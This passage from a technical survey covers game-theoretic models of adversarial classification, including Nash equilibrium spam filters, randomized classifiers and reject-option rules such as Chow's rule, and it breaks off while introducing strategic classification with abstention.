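- Both loss functions are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score.
- Both penalties are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola.
- Each player's set of moves is compact (closed and bounded) and convex, so that it includes every point between any two of its members.

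Under these conditions, each player has exactly one best response to any move by the other, and a small change in the other's move changes that response only slightly. Replacing each move in a pair with the best response to the other therefore defines a continuous map from a compact convex set to itself. Such a map always leaves at least one point unchanged, and at that point both players are playing best responses.

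The hinge loss fails the first condition because it has a corner, and email fails the third if the features record only whether each word is present. As in the Stackelberg theorem, the learner must then assume that the attacker can include fractions of words. Brückner and colleagues expect the resulting filter to be too defensive, though less so than one trained for the worst case.

### Why there may be several equilibria

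Because the model treats all senders as one player, "the attacker" also writes the legitimate mail, and both players want that mail to arrive. They may have more than one way to cooperate. Suppose there is a single legitimate message with one feature z, which starts at 0 and can be raised or lowered by the sender. The filter's score is w·z, and both players have the loss log(1 + e^(wz)), so both want a low score. If ρ and r are both 0.2, this game has three equilibria.

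| Equilibrium | w | z | Cost to each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender lowers the feature | 1.18 | −1.18 | 0.36 |
| Sender raises the feature | −1.18 | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| Neither does anything | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

If the provider expects the first equilibrium and the sender expects the second, then w and z are both 1.18. The score is 1.39, the filter blocks the message, and each player's loss is 1.75. Brückner and colleagues point out that such a mismatch can, in general, cause arbitrarily large losses.

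### The flawed theorem and its correction

Brückner and Scheffer (2009) claimed in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* to have found conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. Christian Kanzow, who later co-authored the 2012 paper, found a flaw in the proof.

The proof uses a matrix J of second derivatives that describes how each player's gradient changes when either player moves. If J is positive definite at every pair of moves, meaning that zᵀJz is positive for every non-zero vector z, there can be at most one equilibrium. If there were two, neither player could lower its cost by moving from either equilibrium towards its strategy in the other, and positive definiteness rules that out.

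The 2009 proof split J into two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each have positive real parts, and concluded that the same holds for their sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4) and (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2. J is also generally not symmetric, so positive eigenvalues would not guarantee that it is positive definite.

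The corrected theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium if the game meets three further conditions. The two loss functions must have the same second derivative at every score. The penalty for rewriting one message must not depend on how the attacker rewrites the others, unless both players give each message the same weight. Finally, the penalties must be large enough:

ρ·r > τ² · Σᵢ cᵢaᵢ / (λ·λₐ).

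Here λ and λₐ are the smallest curvatures of the learner's and the attacker's penalty terms before scaling by ρ and r. The quantity τ is half the largest absolute value of the sum of the two losses' first derivatives.

Brückner and colleagues call the condition on second derivatives a crucial restriction. The logistic loss meets it if the attacker's loss for every message is log(1 + e^z), which is the learner's loss for a legitimate message. The players' aims still need not be exact opposites, because the players may weight the messages differently.

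To meet the condition on the penalties, the learner must regularise more strongly when rewriting is lightly penalised. If all messages have equal weight and the attacker's penalty is the average squared distance, it is enough that ρ·r exceeds 1. In the example with three equilibria, ρ·r was only 0.04. That game has more than one equilibrium only when ρ·r is below 1/4, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

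### The Nash SVM

To apply the theorem to a support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues replace the hinge loss with a smooth function that they call the trigonometric loss. For a score z and label y,

- the loss is −yz if yz < −s,
- it is (s − yz)/2 − (s/π)·cos(π·yz/2s) if yz lies between −s and s,
- it is 0 if yz > s.

The constant s > 0 sets the width of the curved part. With s = 1, a message on the decision boundary has a loss of 0.18, and one on the wrong side with yz = −2 has a loss of 2. As with the hinge loss, messages well inside the correct side have no loss, so the classifier depends on only some of the training examples. The attacker's loss is the same function with y = −1 for every message, which gives it the required second derivative.

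Brückner and colleagues compute the equilibrium in two ways. One measures how far a pair of moves is from equilibrium by adding up how much each player could reduce its loss by changing only its own move. This sum is zero only at an equilibrium. In each round, the algorithm computes both best responses and moves both players part of the way towards them, with a step short enough to reduce the sum. It usually needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving several optimisation problems, and training can take up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding ordinary classifier.

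The other algorithm, the extragradient method, avoids computing best responses. Each player takes a trial step that lowers its own objective function, recomputes its gradient at the new point, and uses that gradient for the actual step from the old point. Each round takes less computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds, and neither algorithm was clearly faster.

In tests on 400 emails with random starting points, the algorithms always reached the same equilibrium for Nash logistic regression, the version of the game with the logistic loss, when ρ·r was at least 1. They also did so when ρ·r was between 1/4 and 1. Below 1/4, some runs failed to converge or reached different equilibria.

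### Results on email

Brückner and colleagues could not be sure that real spammers play an equilibrium, so they also tested the filters on mail they had themselves rewritten according to the equilibrium. The table gives the F-measure on the four email collections that Brückner and Scheffer used for the Stackelberg game.

| Collection | SVM, unaltered mail | Nash SVM, unaltered mail | SVM, rewritten mail | Nash SVM, rewritten mail |
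|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| The researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

The gains are small even though the attacker behaves exactly as the model predicts. The Nash SVM gains 0.011 on the provider's mail when the attacker rewrites its messages, but loses 0.016 when the attacker does not.

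The Nash SVM had a clearer advantage on real mail that arrived after the training mail. Out of 80 test parts, it did significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and worse in 2. Against an SVM trained for the worst-case deletion of up to 25 words per spam message, it was better in 57 and worse in 3. The loss function does not explain the gain, since an SVM with the same trigonometric loss but no model of the attacker did worse than the Nash SVM in 74 parts and better in 2. As in the Stackelberg tests, however, the spammers were responding to other filters.

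The learner also has to choose r, which describes how freely the attacker can rewrite messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate r from the newest training mail, but it had almost no effect on performance there, although it did affect performance on the later test mail. They chose r = 2 for the Nash SVM. With the provider's mail, the modelled sender then added an average of 17.9 words to each spam message and deleted 23.8, but changed fewer than one word per legitimate message. These equilibria therefore involved little cooperation between the filter and honest senders.

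### Gaussian classes and a fixed false alarm rate

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification* (Farokhi, 2019), the learner tries to catch as many malicious inputs as possible while passing at least a share 1 − δ of the legitimate ones. The attacker tries to get as many malicious inputs through as possible while keeping the average squared change to them at or below ε. The shares of malicious inputs caught and missed add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and the players' interests are exactly opposed.

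Farokhi assumes that each class has a normal (Gaussian) distribution, known to both players. The attacker may apply one linear transformation to all malicious inputs and add normally distributed noise. The classifier's scores are then also normally distributed, so the error rates depend only on their mean and variance. Farokhi rewrites both players' best-response problems as convex programs and alternates between solving them, moving a smaller fraction of the way towards the best response each time.

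The main test used health records of 70,000 people and modelled the attacker as a life insurance applicant who might forge documents to hide a heart condition. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 1, the ordinary classifier missed 20% of people with heart disease when nobody forged anything, and 97.6% when the attacker responded to it. The equilibrium classifier missed 63.0%, which is far fewer but still most of the people an insurer would be looking for.

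These figures may also understate what an attacker can do. In the attacker's program as printed, a change of variables rescales every term of the objective except the classifier's constant b, so the solution may not be the attacker's best response.

### When no pair of fixed choices is stable

Brückner and colleagues' existence result relies on a continuous range of moves. If the learner has to choose from a short list, there may be no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose a provider can use filter A or filter B, and a spammer can disguise a message to pass either one but not both. A message that gets past A is worth 1 to the spammer, one that gets past B is worth 0.6, and the provider loses what the spammer gains.

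| | Attacker disguises for A | Attacker disguises for B |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner uses A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Learner uses B** | 0 | 0.6 |

If the provider uses A, the spammer disguises spam to evade A, and the provider then prefers B. The spammer responds by disguising spam to evade B, and the provider goes back to A. A provider that must announce a single filter should announce B and lose 0.6.

Now let the provider use A with probability p. Disguising for A earns the spammer p on average, and disguising for B earns 0.6(1 − p). If one of these is larger, the spammer picks that disguise, so the provider does best by making them equal:

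p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.375.

The spammer's expected payoff is then 0.375 whichever disguise it chooses. For the provider to be indifferent too, the spammer must disguise for A with probability 0.375. Neither side can gain by changing only its own probabilities, and the provider's expected loss falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Randomising restores the missing continuity, since p can take any value between 0 and 1. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

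### Which classifiers to mix

A real learner can choose from far more than two classifiers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) allows every way of labelling a finite set of inputs. The attacker chooses an input v and receives a reward R(v), minus a penalty c_d if the learner detects the attack. The learner loses what the attacker gains, plus c_fa for each false alarm. A share p of the inputs comes from attackers, and the rest follow a fixed distribution that both players know.

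In Dritsoula and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. They acknowledge that this doesn't fit email, because a blocked spam message earns nothing. The assumption suits an app store better, where a malicious app may make money for weeks before the store removes it.

Suppose malicious apps come in three levels of aggressiveness, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. The attacker loses 4 when an app is detected, the store loses 2 for each false alarm, and attackers submit 20% of the apps. The table shows how often honest apps resemble each level, and what both sides do in equilibrium.

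| Level | Reward | Share of honest apps | Probability that the store flags it | Probability that the attacker picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 60% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 2 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| High | 3 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The attacker's expected payoff is 1 at every level, since 2 − 0.25 × 4 and 3 − 0.5 × 4 both equal 1. The store is indifferent about flagging medium apps because always flagging them would gain it 0.2 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.48 per submission from detections and lose it 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48 from false alarms. For high-level apps, the gain and loss are both 0.16. Low-level apps are not worth flagging because too many honest apps resemble them.

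With fixed rules, this game would have no equilibrium. If the store flagged only high-level apps, attackers would submit medium-level ones. The store would then prefer to flag only medium-level apps, and attackers would return to high-level ones.

The store can flag apps with these probabilities using only thresholds on the reward. It flags medium and high apps with probability 0.25, only high apps with probability 0.25, and nothing with probability 0.5. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in general, the learner does no worse by using only classifiers that flag every input whose reward reaches some threshold. With n possible inputs, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2ⁿ to n + 1.

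Apart from special rules at the ends of the range, the equilibrium probabilities are

- (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)/c_d for the threshold at reward rᵢ, where rᵢ₋₁ is the next lower reward,
- [(1 − p)/p]·(c_fa/c_d)·P(rᵢ) for an attack with reward rᵢ, where P(rᵢ) is the share of honest inputs at that reward.

The attacker thus imitates honest behaviour, but only among the more rewarding inputs. The attacker's reward determines the shape of the decision boundary, so a linear classifier is generally suboptimal unless the reward is linear in the features.

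Only the false alarm cost keeps the game from being zero-sum, and the attacker cannot influence it. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and the learner's equilibrium strategy limits its expected loss even if the attacker plays something else. That guarantee depends on the learner knowing the reward function and the two costs.

### Attackers with unknown aims

A bank may not know whether a thief wants to make one large purchase or many small ones. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, extend the model to several types of attacker. The learner knows what each type would gain or lose from each input, but not which type it faces. An attacker of type i gains Uᵢ(v) if input v gets through and loses Dᵢ(v) if the learner detects it. The model can therefore also describe spam, where the spammer earns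 nothing from a blocked message.

In equilibrium, the learner caps the expected gain of each type at some value Gᵢ. The lowest detection probability that enforces all the caps is

π(v) = max(0, maxᵢ [Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [Uᵢ(v) + Dᵢ(v)]).

To apply it, the learner draws a number t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags v if π(v) is at least t. The learner only has to find one number per type of attacker, however many inputs are possible. Lower caps mean smaller losses to attackers but more false alarms.

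Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card payments from 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assume a single type of thief, who gains the payment amount A if the payment goes through and nothing otherwise. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. The formula becomes π = max(0, 1 − G/A). The bank therefore never blocks payments up to G, and a thief who attempts a larger one has an expected gain of G.

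Raising G by €1 costs the bank €1 for each fraudulent payment and saves it €ℓ for each honest payment above G. At the best G, the total cost and saving are equal, so the share of honest payments above G is 0.00172/(0.99828·ℓ). That share is 29% for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3% for ℓ = 0.074. In Roussillon and Loiseau's results, the bank blocks a €700 payment with a probability of about 0.9 when ℓ = 0.006 and 0.1 when ℓ = 0.074, which corresponds to caps of about €70 and €630.

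The learner can estimate the caps from a labelled sample with a linear program, without knowing in advance how common each type of attacker is or how honest inputs are distributed. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of missing the exact optimum falls exponentially as the sample grows, though possibly very slowly. Their example replaces the real frauds in the data with the modelled thief, so it illustrates the strategy but doesn't test how well it would stop actual fraud.

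### Games with small perturbations

In research on image classifiers, the attacker can usually change a given input by at most ε. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies this as a zero-sum game with infinitely many moves. The learner can choose any classifier with a continuous decision function. The attacker knows the data distribution and can alter inputs of both classes.

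If the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, a trivial equilibrium in pure strategies can exist. For example, two classes might have bell-shaped distributions on a line. The attacker moves every input a distance ε towards the boundary, including inputs too far away to cross it. The best boundary stays in the middle, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

This equilibrium disappears if the attacker has any reason to avoid pointless changes. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium when the attacker is penalised either for each altered input or in proportion to the distance moved. Under either penalty, the attacker's best response is to alter only inputs close enough to reach the boundary. Suppose the classifier labels everything to the right of 0 as positive. The attacker moves all positive inputs between 0 and ε to the boundary or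 just past it, which leaves only negative inputs in that strip. The learner then does better by labelling the strip negative, and the attacker's old move is no longer a best response.

They also prove that for any fixed classifier there is a mixture with a better worst-case result. To see where the gain comes from, suppose 60% of messages are spam and 40% are honest. The filter always blocks undisguised spam, but the attacker can disguise spam to look exactly like the honest messages. The attacker gains 1 for each spam message delivered and loses 0.2 for each one disguised, while the learner loses 1 for each honest message blocked. As in the penalised game, the learner's loss on spam equals the attacker's net gain.

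| Filter's treatment of messages that look honest | Cost from spam | Cost from honest mail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deliver | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always block | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Block with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.32 |

At a blocking probability of 0.8, the attacker makes no net gain from using a disguise. The learner therefore deters the attack without blocking every legitimate message.

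Pinot and colleagues leave open whether an equilibrium exists when the players randomise. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let the learner draw its classifier at random and the attacker draw its perturbations at random, within a fixed budget and without a penalty. They prove that this game has zero duality gap, meaning that von Neumann's minimax equality holds here too and which side commits first does not matter. The result requires a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition. It guarantees pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by switching, but an exact equilibrium needs further conditions on the set of classifiers.

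### How much randomising gains

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Pinot and colleagues' mixture reached an accuracy of 0.55 under a gradient attack, compared with 0.42 for a single network trained against attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that such gains come from weak tests. The usual attack on a mixture follows the gradient of the average loss, and they show that it can miss changes that would fool one of the classifiers. Under an attack they designed for mixtures, the mixtures were less robust than a single network trained against attacks.

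There is also a theoretical objection to randomising. Gnecco-Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that for any randomised classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier does at least as well against an attacker with a budget but no penalty. To see why, let π(x) be the probability that the randomised filter flags x. The learner can produce the same probabilities by drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flagging x if π(x) > t. Whatever the value of t, a spammer's best move is to the reachable point where π is lowest. Keeping t secret therefore doesn't protect the learner, so the randomised filter's error is the average of the errors of the fixed filters, one for each t. At least one of those fixed filters does no worse than the average.

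The argument assumes that the attacker cares only about getting through. Secrecy matters in the app store because an attacker who knew the threshold would choose the most rewarding level below it. It also matters in the example with the disguise penalty, where a spammer who knew that the filter would deliver the message would disguise it despite the penalty. Without that penalty, always blocking would be the best policy, and randomising would gain nothing.

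The learner must also be able to use the better fixed classifier. In the two-filter example, a provider that ran both filters and blocked whatever either one flagged would stop both disguises. But the example allows only one filter at a time, and it leaves out the legitimate mail that the two filters together would block.

The calculation for the two filters also assumes one attempt per spammer. If the provider picks a filter at random for each message and sending costs almost nothing, the spammer can keep sending both versions until one gets through.

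## How a reject rule is derived when nobody manipulates the inputs

A provider that picks a filter at random still labels every message. It could instead send doubtful messages to a human reader. The classical theory of when to do this assumes that nobody is trying to fool the filter.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and a rejection costs c. Let η(x) be the probability that a message with features x is spam. On average, calling the message spam costs 1 − η(x), calling it legitimate costs η(x), and sending it to the reader costs c. The filter should choose the cheapest option, so it should abstain when both labels cost more than c, which means

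max(η(x), 1 − η(x)) < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If the more likely classes of three messages have probabilities 0.95, 0.7 and 0.55, labelling all three gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.80. Under Chow's rule, the filter labels only the first message and rejects the other two, which reduces the expected loss to 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.45.

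If c is 0.5 or more, rejecting is never better than choosing the more likely label, because that label is wrong at most half the time. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, interpret c as the highest error probability that the provider will tolerate on any one input. A provider that cannot choose a value for c can plot the error rate against the rejection rate and pick a point on the curve. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes this plot as a common way to show the trade-off.

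The two kinds of error may also carry different losses. Suppose the loss is 10 for blocking a legitimate message and 1 for delivering spam, and c is still 0.2. The expected loss is then η for delivering and 10(1 − η) for blocking. The filter should deliver when η is below 0.2, block when η is above 0.98, and reject in between. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues state Chow's rule as two such thresholds on the class probability in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (2008).

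### Why an SVM score is not a probability

Chow's rule needs η(x), but an SVM produces only the score f(x), and the hinge loss gives it no reason to score a 55% chance of spam differently from a 95% chance. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s.

When η is above one half, this falls until s reaches 1 and then rises, so the ideal score is exactly 1 for both messages. A threshold below 1 rejects neither, and a threshold of 1 or more rejects both. Wegkamp and Yuan (2011) point out in *Support vector machines with a reject option* that no positive threshold on this ideal score gives the optimal rule.

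The logistic loss does not have this problem. Its ideal score is log(η/(1 − η)), so with c = 0.2 the filter can reject whenever the score is between −log 4 and log 4 (about −1.39 to 1.39).

A real SVM doesn't reach the ideal score either. The penalty on large weights and the limits of a linear function keep its score from jumping between −1 and 1, so inputs with scores near zero are often the doubtful ones.

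### Thresholds chosen after training

The simplest solution takes advantage of this. Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, train an ordinary linear SVM and then add two thresholds. The SVM labels x as positive if f(x) > t₊ and negative if f(x) < t₋, and it rejects everything in between. They choose the thresholds that minimise

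E + w_r·R,

where E is the error rate, R is the share of inputs rejected, and w_r is the weight on rejections.

Suppose the toy filter scores ten labelled messages. Three score below −1 and are legitimate, and two score above 1 and are spam. The other five score between −0.5 and 0.8, and three of them are on the wrong side of zero. Labelling everything gives E = 0.3. With w_r = 0.2, rejecting the five in the middle leaves no errors and gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

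This method needs neither probabilities nor retraining, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) describes it as common for linear models. However, Rocha Filho and his co-authors count errors on the training data, which the SVM has already fitted, so messages held back from training would give a more realistic estimate. The SVM also places its boundary without accounting for the option to reject.

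### A hinge loss that includes the cost of rejecting

Bartlett and Wegkamp put the rejection cost into the training. With z = y·f(x), their loss is

- 1 − az if z < 0,
- 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1,
- 0 if z ≥ 1.

This is the hinge loss with a steeper slope, a, on the wrong side of the boundary. The correct value of a follows from Chow's rule. For an input with spam probability η, a score s between 0 and 1 has the expected loss

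η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + as) = 1 + [a(1 − η) − η]s.

If the bracket is positive, raising the score above zero increases the loss. The bracket changes sign at η = a/(1 + a). Under Chow's rule the filter should start calling messages spam at η = 1 − c, and setting the two equal gives

a = (1 − c)/c.

By symmetry, lowering the score below zero increases the loss when η is above c. The ideal score is therefore 0 wherever Chow's rule rejects, 1 where it classifies the message as spam and −1 where it classifies it as legitimate. With c = 0.5, the slope is 1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. With c = 0.2, the slope is 4. The table shows the expected losses for the three messages, with spam as the more likely class.

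| Spam probability | Ordinary hinge, score 0 | Ordinary hinge, score 1 | Steeper hinge, score 0 | Steeper hinge, score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.25 |

A score of 1 has a lower expected loss than a score of 0 for all three messages under the ordinary hinge loss, but only for the 0.95 message under the steeper loss. The lowest expected losses under the steeper loss add up to 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. Multiplying this sum by c gives 0.45, the expected cost under Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that this relation always holds.

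Training remains a convex problem because the new loss is the hinge loss plus (1 − 2c)/c times max(0, −z). For the spam message with two misspellings, which scored −1.5, the loss rises from 2.5 to 2.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 7.

A trained score will rarely be exactly 0 or ±1, so the filter rejects when |f(x)| is at most some threshold δ. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that with δ = 1/2,

excess cost ≤ 2c × excess loss,

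where each excess is the gap to the lowest value that any function could reach. With c = 0.2, a filter whose expected loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has an expected cost within 0.02 of Chow's rule. The guarantee says nothing about whether the filter can get that close. If the best linear function is far from the ideal score, more data will not close the gap.

The amount of data needed depends on how often η falls near c or 1 − c, where the filter must distinguish inputs with nearly equal probabilities. If the learner chooses from a finite set of functions and η stays away from both values, the error due to limited data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Without such a condition, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Grandvalet and colleagues derive a similar loss from the observation that a classifier only needs to estimate probabilities accurately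 near the two thresholds.

### Experiments with the steeper loss

Bartlett and Wegkamp report no experiments, but Wegkamp and Yuan report some with c = 0.25, which makes a = 3. Wegkamp and Yuan also replace the penalty on ‖w‖² with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to zero and turns training into a linear program.

In Wegkamp and Yuan's simulation, each run had 50 training examples per class and 200 features, only two of which differed between the classes. Over 200 runs, the SVM with the reject option generally came closer to the lowest possible cost than an ordinary SVM that had to label every input. Rejecting could reduce the cost only modestly, because even a classifier that knew both distributions exactly would have an expected cost of 0.159 per input without rejecting and 0.127 if it rejected the most doubtful 27%. The comparison also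 doesn't separate the effect of the new loss from the benefit of rejecting, because Wegkamp and Yuan did not add rejection thresholds to the ordinary SVM.

They also trained an SVM on 200 points in two dimensions, building its score from 100 bell-shaped functions centred on a grid. The learned reject region resembled the optimal one except in areas without data, where the SVM abstained. A linear SVM would abstain in those areas only near its boundary, because its score grows with distance from the boundary. This is a weakness if an attacker can place inputs far away.

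### Learning a separate reject function

All these methods reject inputs near the boundary, but the doubtful inputs may be elsewhere. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) give a one-dimensional example in *Learning with Rejection*. For a numerical version, suppose a feature x is uniformly distributed from 0 to 10. Messages with x above 6 are all spam, those between 4 and 6 are all legitimate, and those below 4 are equally likely to be either. With a rejection cost of c = 0.2, the filter should reject only the messages below 4, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

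The best linear score is x − 6. Labelling every message by the sign of this score gives an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. As γ grows, the reject band |x − 6| ≤ γ covers perfectly clear messages around 6 before it reaches the unclear ones below 4. No value of γ brings the cost below 0.20, which is also the cost of rejecting everything. Separate thresholds t₋ and t₊ can reduce it to 0.12 at best, by rejecting every message below 6.

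Here the provider could still get the right region by rejecting all scores below −2. With two features, there may be no correct rule based on the score alone. Suppose x₁ determines the label, except that for some values of x₂ both labels are equally likely. Two messages can then have the same score although only one of them is doubtful, and a rule based on the score alone must accept both or reject both.

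Cortes and colleagues therefore learn two functions, a classifier h and a reject function r, and reject x when r(x) ≤ 0. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this simultaneous learning, as opposed to adding a reject rule to a finished classifier. The main training loss is

max(1 + ½[r(x) − y·h(x)], c[1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)], 0).

The part containing y·h(x) is large when r accepts an input that h gets wrong. The part multiplied by c grows as r(x) becomes more negative, so rejecting also adds to the loss. The loss is convex in h and r together, and minimising it over all functions gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. h and r can have different kernels, so a linear classifier can have a curved reject region.

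They compared this method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's steeper hinge loss on seven public datasets, using validation data to choose the threshold for the steeper loss. The table gives the average cost per test input and the share of inputs rejected, with c = 0.25.

| Dataset | Cost, steeper hinge | Cost, separate function | Rejected, steeper hinge | Rejected, separate function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
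| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 7% | 4% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 6% | 70% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 14% | 17% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |

The separate function had the lower cost on six datasets, and Cortes and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement on five of the seven, all but australian and liver. Rejecting every input would give a cost of 0.25, so neither method helped much on liver, and the steeper hinge did worse than that on haberman. The result for pima is doubtful. In the other six rows, the cost equals the error figure plus c times the rejected share. For pima, an error figure of 0.043 with 70% rejected gives 0.218 instead of the reported 0.171, which would still be an improvement but a much smaller one.

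Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the steeper hinge's threshold until both methods rejected the same share of inputs, and reported far fewer errors for the separate function. But on the australian dataset, the printed error of the steeper hinge rises from 0.081 to 0.349 when it rejects slightly more inputs. Widening a reject band cannot add errors, so this comparison is hard to rely on.

### More classes and limited sets of functions

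These calibration results concern the best of all possible functions, but a learner has to choose from a limited set, such as linear functions. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) proves bounds that apply to the limited set and allow more than two classes. Given how well a pair of functions minimises the training loss, the bounds limit how far its loss from errors and rejections can be above the lowest in the set. Mao also answers an open question by showing that training losses for a classifier and a separate reject function can lead to the optimal rule with any number of classes.

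Another approach treats rejection as an extra class with its own score and abstains when that score is the highest. Mao gives an example in which this fails with linear scores. A line divides the inputs into two sides. On one side both labels are equally likely, and on the other a second line separates the classes perfectly. A linear reject function can reject exactly the first side. With a linear score for the extra class, the filter rejects where that score is at least |f(x)|. The edge of that region bends where it meets the class boundary, so it cannot match the straight line between the two sides.

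In Mao's experiments on three image datasets, the best results came from training the classifier first with a standard loss and then training the reject function. This consistently beat the extra-class approach, which gave results comparable to training both functions at once. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) offers some theoretical support for ignoring rejection at first. It argues that classification needs special rejection losses only when the set of functions is too limited to contain the optimal classifier, which will often be the case with a linear SVM.

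*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) bases the decision to defer on a ratio of two probability densities and proves that one version of this method is equivalent to Chow's rule.

### Separate error limits for each class

A classifier that minimises total cost can still have a high error rate in a rare class. A bank that approved every payment in Roussillon and Loiseau's card data would miss every fraud, yet its error rate would be only 0.172%. Kalan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the error rate in each class and reject as few inputs as possible within those limits.

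The learner chooses two regions, one for each class, and each region may leave out only a fixed share of its class. The classifier rejects inputs that lie in both regions. Suppose the scores of legitimate mail and spam have normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. A single cut-off at zero misclassifies 16% of each class. To reduce both error rates to 5%, the filter has to reject every score between −0.645 and 0.645, which is 31% of the mail if both classes are equally common.

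With n training examples, the share of unnecessary rejections shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d measures how flexible the set of classifiers is. Kalan and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, so halving this share takes about four times as much data. The learned regions may slightly exceed the error limits. The learner can meet the limits on average by occasionally replacing a region with the whole input space, but it then rejects more inputs.

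### The assumption behind these rules

Like most learning methods, all these rules assume that training data and future inputs share one distribution (stationarity). Cortes and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Kalan and colleagues need it for their guarantees. The probability η(x) describes a population of messages, so it changes when senders change what they write.

Suppose that 95 of last year's messages with certain features were legitimate and 5 were spam. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule delivers such messages at an expected cost of 0.05 each. If spammers now rewrite 95 more messages to have the same features, 100 spam messages will arrive for every 95 legitimate ones, and the filter should leave the reader to classify them all. A filter trained on last year's mail still delivers them as legitimate, at an expected cost of 0.51 each.

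## Where to abstain when the sender of the input reacts

If the provider retrained its filter on the rewritten messages, Chow's rule would have the right probabilities again, but only until senders noticed which messages now went to the reader. To plan for that reaction, the learner has to treat the reject rule as a move in a game. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) present what they believe is the first such game in strategic classification. This field studies classifiers that judge people who can spend money or effort to change how they appear.

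The learner moves first and announces a classifier f and a reject rule r. If a sender shows the features z, then f(z) = 1 is the decision the sender wants, such as delivering a message or approving a loan, and f(z) = 0 is a refusal. "Positive" therefore means good for the sender here, whereas the toy filter's +1 meant spam. The decision stands if r(z) = 1, and the learner abstains if r(z) = 0. A sender with true features x chooses z to maximise

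U(z | x) = f(z)·r(z) − γ·dist(z, x),

where γ sets the price of moving. An abstention earns the sender nothing, just like a refusal. A sender therefore moves to the nearest point with a positive decision that stands, if getting there costs no more than 1, and otherwise stays put.

The learner minimises the expected loss

L(f, r) = E[ℓ(f(x̂), y)·r(x̂) + c·(1 − r(x̂))],

where x̂ is what the sender shows in response, y is the true label, ℓ is the loss from a wrong decision and c is the cost of abstaining. Moving changes what the learner sees but not y, in the way that embellishing a CV doesn't make an applicant better qualified. Some senders are qualified (y = 1) and some are not, and both kinds move when it pays.

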